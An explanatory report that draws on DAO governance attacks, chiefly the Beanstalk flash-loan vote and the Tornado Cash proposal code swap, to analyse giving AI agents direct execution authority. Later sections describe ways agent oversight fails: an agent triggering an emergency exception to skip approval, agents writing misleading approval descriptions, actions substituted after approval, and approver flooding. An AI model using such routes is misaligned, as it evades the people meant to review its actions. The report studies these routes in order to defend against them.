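# What attacks on DAO governance teach about letting AI agents carry out decisions directly

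## How a DAO turns a vote into an action, and how an AI agent does the same

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is an organization whose rules for proposing, voting and spending are written in software on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The software consists of smart contracts, programs that run as written when someone triggers them. Most DAOs issue a governance token, a tradable token whose holders can vote, usually in proportion to how many they hold. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs, compare these tokens to company shares that carry a vote at shareholder meetings. But while managers carry out what shareholders decide, in many DAOs a smart contract carries out the result of the vote, and it can pay out millions of dollars without a treasurer or a board signing anything.

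Many of the largest DAOs run on the Ethereum blockchain. They manage exchanges, lending services and other financial programs, as well as their own treasuries, which total more than $30 billion according to a survey by Feichtinger and colleagues. The survey also covers 28 real incidents and attacks. Most of these exploited people and economics, for example through bought or borrowed votes, whereas security audits of DAOs mostly looked for faults in code.

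This history matters outside blockchains because developers now give AI agents a similar power. A model chooses an action, and software carries it out with no person in between. Blockchains make proposals, votes and payments public, so DAOs provide about ten years of unusually good evidence on how such an arrangement fails and which safeguards help.

### An ordinary proposal

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) lets people use readable names ending in ".eth" in place of long account numbers. Its DAO controls the core contracts of the service and a treasury. In February 2026 token holders voted on ENS DAO's *[EP 6.32] [Executable] Transfer $2.5M USDC from Endowment to wallet.ensdao.eth* (2026), which moved money from the DAO's endowment to the account that pays its bills. (USDC is a token that tracks the US dollar.)

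The DAO needed the transfer because it could not make a payment that voters had already approved. On January 22 someone had submitted a proposal to fund the DAO's working groups, and tests that day showed enough money in the account. Three days later an automatic top-up took out about 616,000 USDC to fund payments to contractors. When the proposal was ready to run, it needed 959,000 USDC, but the account held roughly 505,000. A human treasurer might have paid part of the money and sent the rest a week later, but the DAO had to hold another vote.

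A proposal at ENS normally starts with discussion. ENS DAO's *Process of submitting a Proposal* describes an optional "temperature check" on the forum, then a public draft in which the proposer spells out the exact actions, then the vote. To submit a binding proposal, a person needs at least 100,000 ENS tokens' worth of voting power, which can include power delegated by other holders. A delegate votes on those holders' behalf while they keep their tokens. In most DAOs the early discussion is only a custom, as Feichtinger and colleagues point out, and the on-chain vote is often the only mandatory step, so a stranger with enough tokens can go straight to it.

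OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance*, the manual for software that many DAOs use or adapt, defines the proposal that voters approve as a sequence of actions plus a human-readable description. Each action specifies which contract to call, what to have it do and how much money to send. The software runs only the actions and cannot check that the description matches them, so that check is left to anyone who chooses to do it.

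At ENS somebody often does. In 2025 eth.limo, a gateway to websites that use ENS names, asked on the forum for $109,818.82 to cover legal fees. After four supportive replies, it made a formal proposal. There ethdotlimo.eth (2025), in *[EP 6.20][Executable] Reimbursement for eth.limo’s Legal Fees*, published the encoded payment next to a plain description of it. After voting opened, a post in the thread linked to a simulation of the live proposal, with instructions for rerunning it.

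The proposal to transfer $2.5 million went on-chain on February 7, and voting opened about two hours later. In this kind of vote, the contract takes a snapshot of everyone's voting power around the start, so tokens bought during the vote do not count. Voting closed early on February 14, with 1.55 million votes in favour and 0.04 against (tokens can be divided into fractions). That exceeded ENS's quorum of one million votes, the minimum voting power that must take part or vote in favour.

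In the next step, certification, a contract checks that the proposal reached its quorum and its majority. Someone has to trigger this check by sending a transaction, and in this case nobody did for two and a half days. On February 16, at 1:47 p.m., the proposal entered the timelock, a compulsory wait between approval and execution that lasts two days at ENS. The transfer executed on February 18 at 1:48 p.m. The whole process took eleven days, and for the last four and a half the decision was final unless someone cancelled it.

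OpenZeppelin recommends that the timelock contract itself hold the DAO's money and its rights over other contracts, so that a payment can leave only through the queue. The main reason its manual gives for the wait is to let users who dislike a decision withdraw their assets before it takes effect. The manual also describes an administrator role, which can change who may add items to the queue and who may execute them. The timelock holds this role over itself by default, so a successful proposal can change the permissions that protect the DAO from bad proposals.

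### Who can decline

The judgment of the people who sent the transactions on February 16 and 18 made no difference, because anyone could have sent them. If one person had refused, another could have done it a minute later. Automatic execution means that a decision takes effect because the rules were met, without further human judgment, even if a person still has to send the transaction.

*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 large DAOs on Ethereum and found that half of them vote this way, on-chain. The other half vote off-chain, with members signing votes on a platform called Snapshot. Snapshot reads token balances from the blockchain and produces a public tally, but it has no control over the DAO's contracts. To carry out the result, the DAO usually relies on a multisig, a wallet that acts only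 when a set number of named keyholders sign. The keyholders are typically well-known figures in the DAO, and one DAO in the sample, SuperRare, elects them.

The keyholders can therefore stop a proposal without a formal veto, by not signing it. Pahari and colleagues call this dependence on keyholders a huge risk because a handful of people can block what the members chose, but they also note that the same people can stop a malicious proposal that has won its vote. Both points are correct. I doubt that any design could let keyholders stop malicious proposals without also letting them block legitimate ones, since they must be free to decide which proposals are malicious.

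Off-chain voting is also free, while an on-chain vote costs a transaction fee, which is hardest on small holders. Uniswap, a large exchange, holds an off-chain poll before each binding vote. More people take part in the polls, but the binding votes involve more voting power. A few DAOs have tried to keep voting free without relying on the keyholders' discretion. Under what Pahari and colleagues call optimistic certification, anyone can put down a deposit and assert the result of an off-chain vote. The assertion stands unless somebody challenges it. If somebody does, token holders of a different project decide who was right, and the loser forfeits the deposit.

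ENS DAO uses both kinds of vote. Its *Voting Period Bulletin* (2025) separates "social" proposals, which run for five days on Snapshot and cover matters that no contract can enforce, from "executable" ones, which run for seven days on-chain and then enter the timelock. Requests for working-group money must pass a social vote before they go into an executable proposal. An executable proposal does exactly what is written in it, and the bulletin gives a small example: in February 2026 the DAO approved the registration of a name, found a clerical error in the proposal, and had to hold a fresh vote in March.

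### Tight and loose coupling

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave this difference its usual names in a December 2017 essay, which appears in his *Proof of Stake*. The essay is about votes on a blockchain's own rules. Buterin calls a vote tightly coupled if the protocol carries out the result, and loosely coupled if the result only helps people coordinate and the change happens when users choose to install the new software.

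Loosely and tightly coupled votes differ in who has to act. After a loosely coupled vote, people who object can keep running the software they have. After a tightly coupled vote, the change takes effect by default, and objectors have to organize a hard fork, a split in which part of the community moves to different software. This difference matters because acting takes a lot of effort. If it took none, the two kinds of vote would be equivalent, since anyone unhappy with a tightly coupled vote could install software that undoes it.

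Buterin also argues that a community can agree to ignore a loosely coupled vote if it believes someone bought it. Ethereum's informal coin poll, Carbonvote, excluded accounts that belonged to known exchanges, since an exchange could vote with its customers' deposits. A tightly coupled system has no equally simple remedy, because it would have to vote on which accounts to exclude.

Buterin was sceptical that a DAO could write its limits into the code instead, and used Bitcoin's cap of 21 million coins to show why. Programmers could double the supply without touching the line of code that sets the cap, by adding a second coin that trades one for one with the first. People would see at once that this violated the point of the cap, but a program that checks only that line would not detect the violation.

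On-chain DAOs are tightly coupled in this sense. DAOs that pair Snapshot with a multisig are more loosely coupled, but a few keyholders decide for everyone, instead of each user deciding what to run as the essay describes. Members who lose a vote over a treasury can copy the software but can't take the money with them. For this reason, Buterin argued in his 2021 essay *Governance* that many applications that hold assets need formal on-chain governance.

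### The case for automatic execution

There are still good reasons to let the contract act. People built DAOs in large part to get rid of officials who could receive a lawful instruction and not act on it. If five keyholders must sign every payment, those five govern, whatever the token holders were told, and any of them may be absent, under pressure or personally opposed to the result. On-chain voting removes the keyholders, so a contractor whose funding has passed does not have to stay on good terms with anyone to receive it.

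Outsiders also benefit. Someone who deposits money in a lending service governed by a DAO can read in advance what it takes to change the terms and how long a change must wait, without knowing who the keyholders are or guessing how they would behave in a crisis. This works at large scale. In December 2025, a Uniswap vote cleared the way for the exchange to destroy 100 million of its own tokens after a two-day timelock (The Block, *Uniswap governance passes major 'UNIfication' proposal; 100 million token burn imminent*, 2025). Holders could plan around that date without relying on a promise from management.

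According to Buterin, supporters also claim that formal votes let a system change quickly and make visible a power that would otherwise drift to an informal group of developers. He himself thought tight coupling was reasonable for a few settings that need frequent adjustment, such as the limit on how much activity fits into one Ethereum block, but was much more doubtful about using it to control everything. For larger questions he preferred "multifactorial consensus", in which a coin vote counts alongside the developers' agreement, the users' views and established norms.

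Automatic execution is both useful and risky because the contract must carry out any vote that meets its rules, whether the vote is legitimate or bought. At Synthetify, one of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues mention, an attacker acquired enough voting power to pass a proposal that sent the treasury to the attacker, and the contract worked correctly throughout.

### The social-consensus buffer

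A DAO can leave room between a decision and its effect for people to catch a mistake. This report calls that room the social-consensus buffer. It consists of time, people who check proposals, and the power to refuse them. At ENS, a two-day timelock adds time beyond the voting period. The people who check proposals include some who rerun the code of a live proposal and post what they find. The Security Council, a multisig with eight keyholders, can cancel a proposal if any four of them agree.

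The delay, the review and the power to cancel depend on one another. A two-day delay protects nobody if no one reads the queue. If readers find a theft in the queue but can't cancel it, they can only warn others and withdraw their own money. A council with full power to cancel can't stop a proposal that passes and executes within seconds.

ENS went without the third part for some years. When ENS DAO proposed adding a Security Council, it explained that its treasury was growing while active delegates held a falling share of the tokens, so an attacker might one day buy control for less than the treasury was worth. The DAO could already cancel a queued proposal, but only through the same voting process the attacker would then control. The council is a veto layer, meaning that it can cancel an approved action but cannot start one. ENS DAO's *[Executable] Establishing a new Security Council* (2026),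 which went to a vote in July 2026 as the first council's term was ending, keeps that limit and lets the council's power expire after two years unless the DAO extends it.

In each of the cases that follow, at least one part of the buffer was missing, or one part worked and limited the damage.

### From an instruction to a tool call

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by calling tools that change something outside the conversation. It has direct execution authority if it has standing permission to make such changes without a human approving each one. Suppose a company asks an agent to remove old test accounts from its customer database.

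The model can act on the database only through a surrounding program, which developers often call a harness. The harness gathers the model's input: the user's request, the company's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and whatever the agent has read so far, such as files, error messages or web pages. The model then produces more text. When the next step requires a tool, part of that text takes a fixed form that names the tool and fills in the details, here the database and the accounts to delete. Producing this text does not itself change anything in the database. The model may also write a sentence or two about what it intends, but as with a DAO's proposal, the description is separate from the action, and only the action runs.

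The harness then checks the request against its settings. If the settings require approval, the harness shows the request to a person, who can allow or refuse it. If the agent has direct execution authority, the harness immediately sends the command with the agent's credentials, the key or password that the database accepts. The database checks that the credentials permit a deletion, but not whether these are the test accounts. The database deletes the accounts, the harness adds the result to the model's text, and the model moves on to its next call. A long task may involve hundreds of these rounds, and an agent that waits for approval at every step saves people little work, which is the main reason they grant the authority.

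An agent's authority to carry out decisions directly therefore comes from its settings and credentials. With a read-only key, the same model could still generate the same request, but the database would reject it.

| Step | In a DAO | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What may happen | Proposal | Planned action, in the form of a tool call |
| What steers the choice | Voters and their delegates | Instructions and other inputs that the model reads |
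| Check against the rules | Certification of quorum and majority | Permission settings in the harness |
| Pause before the effect | Timelock | Approval step, if the settings include one |
| Power to refuse | Veto layer, or keyholders who do not sign | Person who rejects the call |
| Effect | Contract moves funds or changes a system | Tool acts with the agent's credentials |

The comparison between a DAO and an AI agent is only partly accurate. For instance, anyone can count how much voting power each DAO member holds, but no rule fixes how much weight a model gives to each thing it reads. The last section discusses how far the comparison holds.

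## Beanstalk, 2022: voting power borrowed and used in one transaction

Beanstalk was a program on Ethereum that issued a token called Bean, which was meant to trade at one US dollar. Most such tokens are backed by dollars or other assets, but Beanstalk relied on credit. To support the price, it borrowed Beans from anyone willing to lend, destroyed them, and promised to repay more later. Its three founders, who worked anonymously under the shared name Publius, launched it in August 2021 and meant it to run without anyone in charge.

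Users received voting power, called Stalk, when they deposited Beans or shares in trading pools that paired Beans with other tokens. Beanstalk DAO's *Disclosures*, a page of risk warnings, explains that Stalk grows with time, so early depositors have more votes per dollar. But even a new deposit carried votes immediately.

Anyone with 0.1% of the Stalk could submit a proposal, and a proposal could run any code, including code that moved other people's deposits. At a Beanstalk town hall on the evening of the attack, the founders defended this choice by saying that their original design had not worked well and that they could not predict which parts would need changing. One participant asked why a vote could send deposits to any address. The founders answered that they had wanted to be able to move deposits to new trading pools, but conceded that in hindsight this might not have been worth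 it. The participant replied that a list of approved addresses could have allowed such moves.

Normally, a proposal could take effect only after voting closed. But under an emergency rule, anyone could execute a proposal before then if it was at least 24 hours old and holders of two thirds of all Stalk supported it.

### A loan that lasts one transaction

On April 16, 2022, an attacker who had deposited about 212,000 Beans submitted two proposals that appeared to be for donating to Ukraine. At 12:24 p.m. UTC the next day, in a single transaction, the attacker borrowed about a billion dollars, converted it into tokens that Beanstalk accepted, deposited them, voted and triggered the emergency route. The proposal transferred the depositors' assets to the attacker, who used them to repay the loan and kept the rest. *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*, by the blockchain security firm CertiK,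 reports that the attacker held more than 78% of all Stalk, and therefore of the votes, at that instant, counting the Stalk that came from borrowed money.

The billion dollars came from flash loans, which a borrower receives, uses and repays within one Ethereum transaction. If the repayment fails, the network cancels every step of the transaction, including the loan, so the lender needs no collateral. *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (2025) describes an ordinary use, in which a trader with no capital borrows money to buy a token on one exchange, sells it at a higher price on another, repays the loan and keeps the difference.

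Flash loans are also cheap. According to CertiK, the attacker borrowed $1 billion in the three main dollar tokens and repaid $1,000,900,000. Control of the vote therefore cost about $900,000, not counting trading costs and smaller loans in other tokens.

The loan counted as voting power because the emergency route measured support by the deposits present at the moment of execution. A deposit made seconds earlier counted the same as one made months earlier. In *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, Jon Stephens, who runs the auditing firm Veridise, writes that the ordinary route did not have this weakness because voting closed before execution and later deposits had no weight. He also notes that every check in the emergency code worked as written. The proposal was old enough, voting was still open, and more than two thirds of the Stalk supported it.

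This rule had existed since launch, and the founders said nobody exploited it earlier because the trading pools had been too small. An attacker needed to acquire a huge quantity of Beans and pool shares at once, and the pools could not supply enough until they grew sharply in the week before the attack. If so, Beanstalk became vulnerable because it was attracting more money, without any change to its code.

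### A day's wait in the wrong place

Beanstalk's emergency proposals had a 24-hour delay, but it ran from the proposal's submission, not from the vote. Many summaries of the attack leave this delay out, and Dotcom writes in *Common Vulnerabilities* that emergency votes had no time delay. During the 24 hours, anyone could read the proposal, but there was no voting result to react to. The decisive votes and the execution then happened in one transaction, so nobody could intervene between them. At ENS, the two-day timelock starts after the vote, so people know what is about to happen and can still cancel it.

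Maker, then the largest lending service on Ethereum, had already faced this problem in February 2020. Its voters could elect a contract that controlled all the collateral in the system, worth about $470 million, and a newly elected contract took control immediately. *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (Gudgeon, Perez and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker could in principle win such an election with a flash loan, although the lending pools were still too small. The researchers told Maker, which within two weeks introduced a 24-hour delay between the election and its effect. Beanstalk launched eighteen months later with a delay of the same length, but put it before the decisive vote instead of after it.

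Beanstalk Farms, the project's development team, noticed the proposals that day but did not recognize them as an attack. These were the first proposals the team had not known about in advance. The team read one as a donation and took the other for a duplicate. Benjamin Weintraub, one of the founders, said at the town hall that they found it strange but "didn't think much of it."

A participant argued that running the proposal on a copy of the blockchain would have revealed the theft. Weintraub was unsure, and Stephens gives a reason for doubt. When the attacker submitted the harmful proposal, it pointed to an address that did not yet contain code, so reviewers could not have read what it would do, but they could have treated the empty address as a reason to stop it. The founders had the power to do so, since after the theft they used their control of the contract to pause Beanstalk and remove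 its voting system. But Weintraub acknowledged that nobody had the job of checking proposals.

### What the loss figures measure

The attacker never had $182 million, the best-known figure for the attack, though *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022) presented it as the amount stolen. CertiK traced 24,830 ether, Ethereum's own currency, worth about $76 million. The attacker also took 36 million Beans, which quickly lost most of their value, and Beanstalk Farms later destroyed those left in the attacker's contract. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) puts the theft of users' non-Bean assets at about $77 million.

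The $182 million is an estimate of the whole protocol's loss. The founders said at a town hall that it was larger than the other figure because it included Beans at their price before the attack. Stephens attributes the difference to loan repayments and trading costs. The founders' explanation is more convincing, because repaying the loan only returned money that had never belonged to Beanstalk. The difference of about $105 million is also close to the value of all the Beans then in existence, about 108 million by the founders' estimate.

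### The dispute over the audit

The security firm Omniscia completed Beanstalk's first audit fifteen days before the attack. Omniscia (2022) reported 76 findings and concluded, after the developers dealt with them, that "no outstanding issues remain within the codebase." But Beanstalk Farms' *Omniscia Audit of Beanstalk Completed* (2022) specified that the audit covered the core contracts only "through BIP-7", the seventh in a numbered series of proposals in which the attacker's were numbers 18 and 19.

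After the attack, Omniscia said the developers had added the exploited code after its initial audits, according to TechTarget's *Cryptocurrency theft leaves Beanstalk Farms future in doubt*. The founders rejected this, saying the emergency route had been there since launch and was part of the code Omniscia reviewed. They acknowledged that later changes were unaudited but denied that any of these had made the attack possible.

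Omniscia and the founders seem to have meant different parts of the system. By the founders' account, Omniscia meant the tokens that later proposals had added to the list of accepted deposits, which the attacker used. The founders meant the rule for counting votes. That rule was the more basic fault, and the project itself blamed the attack on the lack of a measure of support that could resist flash loans, in a summary quoted in The Paypers' *Beanstalk reports USD 182 mln attack*.

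Stephens is sympathetic to auditors because normal tests use realistic balances, and a tester would have to imagine the attack before testing for a depositor who acquires most of the votes in one transaction. He adds that such takeovers were largely undocumented when Beanstalk launched. However, the work of Gudgeon and colleagues on Maker was already public. In late April, voters approved *BFP-66*, a Beanstalk Farms proposal to spend $200,000 originally reserved for Omniscia on an audit by another firm.

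### People between the vote and its effect

Beanstalk stayed paused for almost four months. At the town hall, the founders had seen no need to abandon on-chain voting and wanted to make it resistant to flash loans, but the relaunch replaced it with off-chain voting. Under Beanstalk Farms' *BIP-21*, which passed on August 5, Publius handed ownership of the contract to a multisig, and Beanstalk restarted the next day. Members now voted through Snapshot, and any change to the contract needed signatures from five of nine keyholders.

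Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Community Multisig* (2022) requires keyholders to check that the code matches the proposal, publish a confirmation, and refuse to execute a proposal that misrepresents its contents. They must follow the vote unless a flash loan or other governance attack has compromised it. The document says that the multisig is not meant to make decisions, but this exception requires the keyholders to judge whether a surprising result came from an attack.

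Beanstalk kept the emergency route but made it safer. According to its governance documentation, a proposal with two-thirds support can still be executed early, but only by the multisig and at least 24 hours after voting opens. The keyholders can also pause the system or install an urgent fix without a vote. Beanstalk's *BCM Process* requires them to announce such fixes publicly.

This protection requires users to trust the keyholders. Publius chose them, and all except Publius are anonymous, even to one another. *Disclosures* warns that they could change the contract arbitrarily or ignore a vote. It says the arrangement is meant to last only until Beanstalk has a secure decentralized system or removes governance altogether.

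### What a snapshot prevents

The usual defence against flash loans is to count votes from a snapshot of earlier balances, as ENS does. If the contract looks up balances from a block that is already complete, a flash loan adds no votes, because the borrower must take out and repay the loan in a single transaction. Beanstalk now goes further under *BIP-35*, counting only the Stalk that a voter held when voting opened and still holds, so withdrawing a deposit also withdraws its votes.

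A delay after the vote is another defence. *Defending the Peg* (2026) argues that the delay makes borrowed voting power invalid, since the borrower must return the tokens before the proposal executes. That is true if the contract counts the votes again at execution. If it keeps the original tally, the borrowed votes still count after the loan has ended, and the delay, unlike a snapshot, helps only if somebody notices and can cancel the proposal.

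A snapshot does not stop someone who holds enough tokens when it is taken. Stephens points out that anyone with enough tokens could have passed the Beanstalk proposal, and that the flash loan only made this cheap. An attacker can still buy votes over time, or borrow tokens for longer by putting up collateral. Feichtinger and colleagues describe what appears to have been an attempt to use borrowed tokens this way at Maker in early 2022, when someone borrowed a large number of governance tokens but returned them without voting after others noticed. To make temporary control harder, some DAOs count only tokens that holders have locked up for a period. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) proposes time-weighted snapshots.

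A snapshot can also work against defenders. If they learn of a hostile proposal after the snapshot, they cannot add to their voting power by buying or delegating more tokens, so the amount of warning they get matters. Pahari and colleagues found that eight of the DAOs they studied had no delay between submission and voting, while eleven waited between one and seven days. With little or no delay, an attacker can buy tokens and submit a proposal almost simultaneously, before opponents have time to organize.

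Developers of AI agents face a similar choice when they allow exceptions to human approval. Suppose a company normally requires approval for changes to its live systems, but lets an agent act alone while a monitor reports an emergency. If the agent can trigger that alert, or if a brief false reading is enough to lift the approval requirement, the agent can make changes without approval when there is no emergency. Because emergency actions skip review, they are the ones most worth restricting. The company could let the agent restart a service but not delete its data. A separate system that the agent cannot alter should also confirm that the emergency has lasted for some time and is still happening when the agent acts.

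## Tornado Cash, 2023: the code that ran was not the code voters had read

In May 2023 an attacker took control of the DAO behind Tornado Cash by winning an ordinary vote, without a flash loan or an emergency rule. Voters could read the proposal's code, but the attacker replaced it after they approved it, and the DAO's software ran the replacement. At Beanstalk, nobody could read the harmful code when the proposal appeared because it did not exist yet.

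Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides where money on Ethereum came from. A user deposits a fixed amount of ether into a shared pool and later withdraws the same amount to a different account. If enough people use the pool, an observer can't tell which deposit belongs to which withdrawal. Some people use mixers to keep their savings or donations private, and criminals use them to launder money. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, citing its use by North Korean hackers and others.

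### What the DAO could change

The developers published the first contracts in 2019 and could at first alter the pools. They gave up that ability in 2020, in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, as Judge Willett (2024) recounts in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, an appeals court ruling on the sanctions. They announced the DAO and its governance token, TORN, only afterwards, so the DAO never had power over these pools. Its members could approve new projects and change some optional features.

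One of these features is a registry of relayers. Withdrawing from a pool costs a network fee, and users who send ether to a new account to pay it may reveal that they own the account. A relayer pays the fee instead and deducts it from the withdrawal. Most relayed withdrawals also earn a small fee for TORN holders who have locked their tokens in the governance contract. Holders must also lock their tokens to vote, so the contract held both the DAO's votes and hundreds of thousands of tokens that a thief could sell.

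### A familiar proposal

On May 20 the DAO approved a proposal that was supposed to penalize cheating participants in the network, according to *Issue 28* of White's newsletter on the crypto industry. The proposer presented it as a repeat of an upgrade that had already passed, and Feichtinger and colleagues attribute its approval to this resemblance. But the new proposal contained a function that the earlier one lacked, as the security researcher samczsun pointed out in posts summarized in The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023). The 2026 attack on the lending service Term Finance also involved a misleadingly routine title.

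The extra function let the attacker replace the approved code with different code. The DAO's rules did not require the code to stay the same between the proposal and its execution, so the governance contract ran the replacement. The new code credited the attacker with 1.2 million fake votes. Legitimate holders had about 700,000, so the attacker controlled roughly 63% of the vote and could pass any proposal.

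### What the attacker took

The attacker withdrew 10,000 votes as TORN tokens, sold them for $25,600, and then drained the other locked tokens, for a total of 483,000 TORN. These would have been worth about $3.5 million at the May 20 high of $7.30, but the price fell by almost half within a day. The first 379,000 tokens sold on-chain brought in only about $680,000. Later estimates of the total, by White and by Fortune (2023), were a little over $1 million. The attacker sent some of the proceeds through Tornado Cash to hide where they went.

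Samczsun noted that the attacker could also have disabled the router, another core part of the service. But the attacker could not alter or drain the main pools. L2BEAT's *Tornado Cash* describes their contracts as having no administrator, no pause function and no way to upgrade them, so money can leave only with a valid cryptographic proof.

One smaller pool, Nova, was upgradeable and held about 500 ether, worth some $900,000. According to Blockworks' *Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?*, any upgrade had to wait seven days, which gave users time to withdraw. The DAO's treasury may also have had some protection. The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO votes to take partial control over treasury funds* (2022) describes a wallet that needed four of six signatures, with the DAO as one signatory. If that arrangement still applied in 2023, the attacker controlled only one of the four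 signatures needed.

Most users' deposits were safe because the DAO had never had authority over them. But nobody can repair those pools either. According to *Be Careful What You Vote For* (DSHR's Blog, 2023), DAO builders moved away from unchangeable contracts after they learned from an early disaster that they could not fix bugs in them.

### Recovery with the attacker's consent

On May 21 the attacker submitted another proposal, to reset the attacker's votes to zero and return control to the token holders. A forum user called Tornadosaurus-Hex wrote, "We don't even have a choice in regards to this proposal" (quoted in CoinDesk, 2023). TORN rose by as much as 10% on the news, and some members suspected that the proposal was a scheme to move the price.

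The attacker's proposal to hand back control passed on May 26 with 517,000 votes in favour and none against, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023). ForkLog confirmed that it took effect. Blockworks had already counted more than 517,000 votes in favour while voting was still open, so the total barely changed during the rest of the voting period.

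By then the attacker had sold most of the stolen tokens, so the proposal gave the holders back control of the DAO but not that money. They also had to rely on a second proposal from the person who had deceived them with the first. They could read its code, but reading the first proposal's code had not protected them, and they could not have blocked the second one anyway.

Other DAOs have had more to bargain with. Feichtinger and colleagues describe a November 2023 attack on Indexed Finance, an investment service whose community had already proposed making its remaining assets permanently inaccessible. That proposal would have executed first and left the attacker with nothing, and the attacker accepted about $10,000 to withdraw. At Euler Finance, a lending service, a hacker returned $200 million under pressure from lawyers and law enforcement figures, according to Fortune. Tornado Cash's members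 had no such threat to make, and CoinDesk thought the attacker was probably counting on the service being under sanctions.

Tornado Cash's recovery is therefore weak evidence that a DAO can recover from a takeover. It depended on the attacker choosing, for unknown reasons, to give back control after taking the money. To recover reliably, a DAO needs someone who can intervene using a power that the attacker can't gain by taking over the votes.

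### Two separate failures

Samczsun warned after the attack that "proposal descriptions can lie" and "proposal logic can lie too," as quoted in DSHR's Blog. Tornado Cash had two failures, either of which can cause a loss on its own: voters trusted a description, and their approval was not tied to the exact code that would run.

*Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that only 34% of the proposals it checked contained any description of what the code would do. Fewer than a third of those descriptions were complete, so voters could properly compare description and code for only about one proposal in ten. The paper also describes a 2022 attack on the DAO of YAM, a financial project, in which the attacker copied the description of an earlier proposal about returning rewards. The code was written to transfer ownership of the governance contract to the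 attacker.

Even careful reading is less reliable when code can be changed. A Tornado Cash voter who understood every line still could not have known what the replacement would do. But the extra function was a warning sign. Comparing the code line by line with the earlier upgrade would have revealed it, and a reader could have asked why a routine repeat of that upgrade needed it.

### Tying approval to the code

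The direct remedy for the second failure is a hash, a short string computed from a piece of content. In practice, any change to the content produces a different string. The DAO's software can record the code's hash when someone submits a proposal, compute it again at execution, and refuse to run the code if the two differ. After the attack, community developers wrote such a check for Tornado Cash as part of *Governance upgrade to patch exploit*. The Aptos blockchain includes an execution hash in its record of each proposal.

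Designers also need to decide what a contract should do when a proposal's code has changed. In a draft of the Tornado Cash repair, the contract skipped the changed code but marked the proposal as executed so that nobody could try again. *Quick Review*, a comment on the draft, recommended that the contract refuse to execute the proposal and leave it unmarked. Other programs might otherwise conclude that the proposal had run, and an unexecuted proposal would expire anyway 72 hours after its waiting period.

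A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the approved code was safe. In 2024, JavaScript code hidden in another Tornado Cash proposal leaked users' deposit notes to a private server for nearly two months, according to SoS-VO's *Malicious Code in Tornado Cash Governance Proposal Puts User Funds at Risk*. A deposit note represents ownership of money in a pool. The code was harmful from the start, so its fingerprint would have matched. The case also shows that even when the pools can't be changed, a proposal can harm depositors through the software around them.

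A fingerprint may also not cover everything that affects the result. Code often calls other programs, and anyone who can change those programs may be able to change what the code does without changing its fingerprint. Even if no program changes, the result can depend on conditions at execution, such as a market price that determines how much money the contract pays out.

### Running the proposal in advance

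Simulation addresses the first failure by showing voters what a proposal does rather than what its author writes about it. *Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from a DAO's past transactions how its proposals move from submission to execution, then runs each new proposal through the same steps on a simulated blockchain. A language model then has to find a passage in the proposal's description that justifies each resulting action. This worked better than asking the model whether the description and the code matched overall.

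The simulation worked for 89.3% of executed proposals. In tests, the detector caught 98.3% of mismatches on average, and 81.7% of its alarms were correct. Across more than 10,000 proposals, Cai and colleagues identified 69 as clearly malicious and another 475 as careless. The projects concerned have confirmed nine of the 69. In the more realistic of their settings, the detector stopped about 80% of an informed adversary's attempts to evade it by rewriting descriptions.

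A simulation during the vote would have accurately shown what the harmless code did, but not what the code that later replaced it and took over Tornado Cash would do. Simulations should therefore be combined with fingerprints, so that people can judge the code and be sure the same code runs. If outside conditions affect the result, someone should repeat the simulation shortly before execution, while there is still enough time to cancel.

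It also matters who does the check. DSHR's Blog points out that in California a neutral analyst, not the proposer, writes the plain-language summary of a ballot measure. A DAO could hire an auditor to do the same for every proposal. Ronghui Gu, a co-founder of CertiK, told Fortune that such audits were necessary but not yet industry practice, and that they were expensive and slowed voting down. Automated tools cost less. Cyfrin describes one that lets voters decode a proposal for the ZKsync network and compute its fingerprint themselves, but it only helps if they use it.

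### When an agent runs something other than what a person approved

A person who supervises an AI agent faces both failures. A coding agent writes the explanation in its own approval dialog, a problem that *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) credits the researcher Weng with pointing out. The person may therefore approve a description that does not match the command, as Tornado Cash's voters did. What runs can also change after approval. The Hacker News reported in *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) that the code editor Cursor kept accepting an approved tool configuration after someone had changed it, until a July 2025 update made it ask for approval again after every change.

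*Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a safeguard against both problems. A gateway that the agent cannot alter stores the exact tool call and produces the approval message from it. The user's phone signs a fingerprint of the call, and the gateway runs only the stored version. In 27,108 scripted trials and 609 attack cases from AgentDojo, a test suite for agents, the safeguard stopped every attempt to substitute another action or reuse an old approval. Without the link between approval and action, they all succeeded.

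The safeguard did much less against flooding, in which an attacker overwhelms the approver with requests. Flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver. The gateway also can't stop harmful actions that the settings allow without approval.

Like a DAO proposal, an approved command may depend on other files. A deployment script can stay the same while someone changes a configuration file it reads. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* proposes tying approval to the contents of every repository file a run is set up to read.

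Tying an approval to a plan is harder than tying it to a command. If a person approves an agent's plan to remove old test accounts, the individual deletions don't exist yet, so there is nothing exact to fingerprint. The developer could have the agent list the accounts for the person to approve, then block the deletion of any account not on the list. This requires a second approval, but it prevents the agent from acting on a broader reading of "old test accounts" than the person's.

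Even an exact list can go out of date. If a customer starts using one of the accounts after the approval, the list still matches but the deletion is now a mistake. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the facts an approval depends on and checks them again just before the action. In a replay of 42 scripted cases, 15 approvals became invalid after being given. The system held back 14 of those actions and had to compensate for one that had already taken effect. The replay illustrates how the method works under rules the researchers chose. In practice, someone has to know in advance which facts matter and make sure changes to them reach the system.

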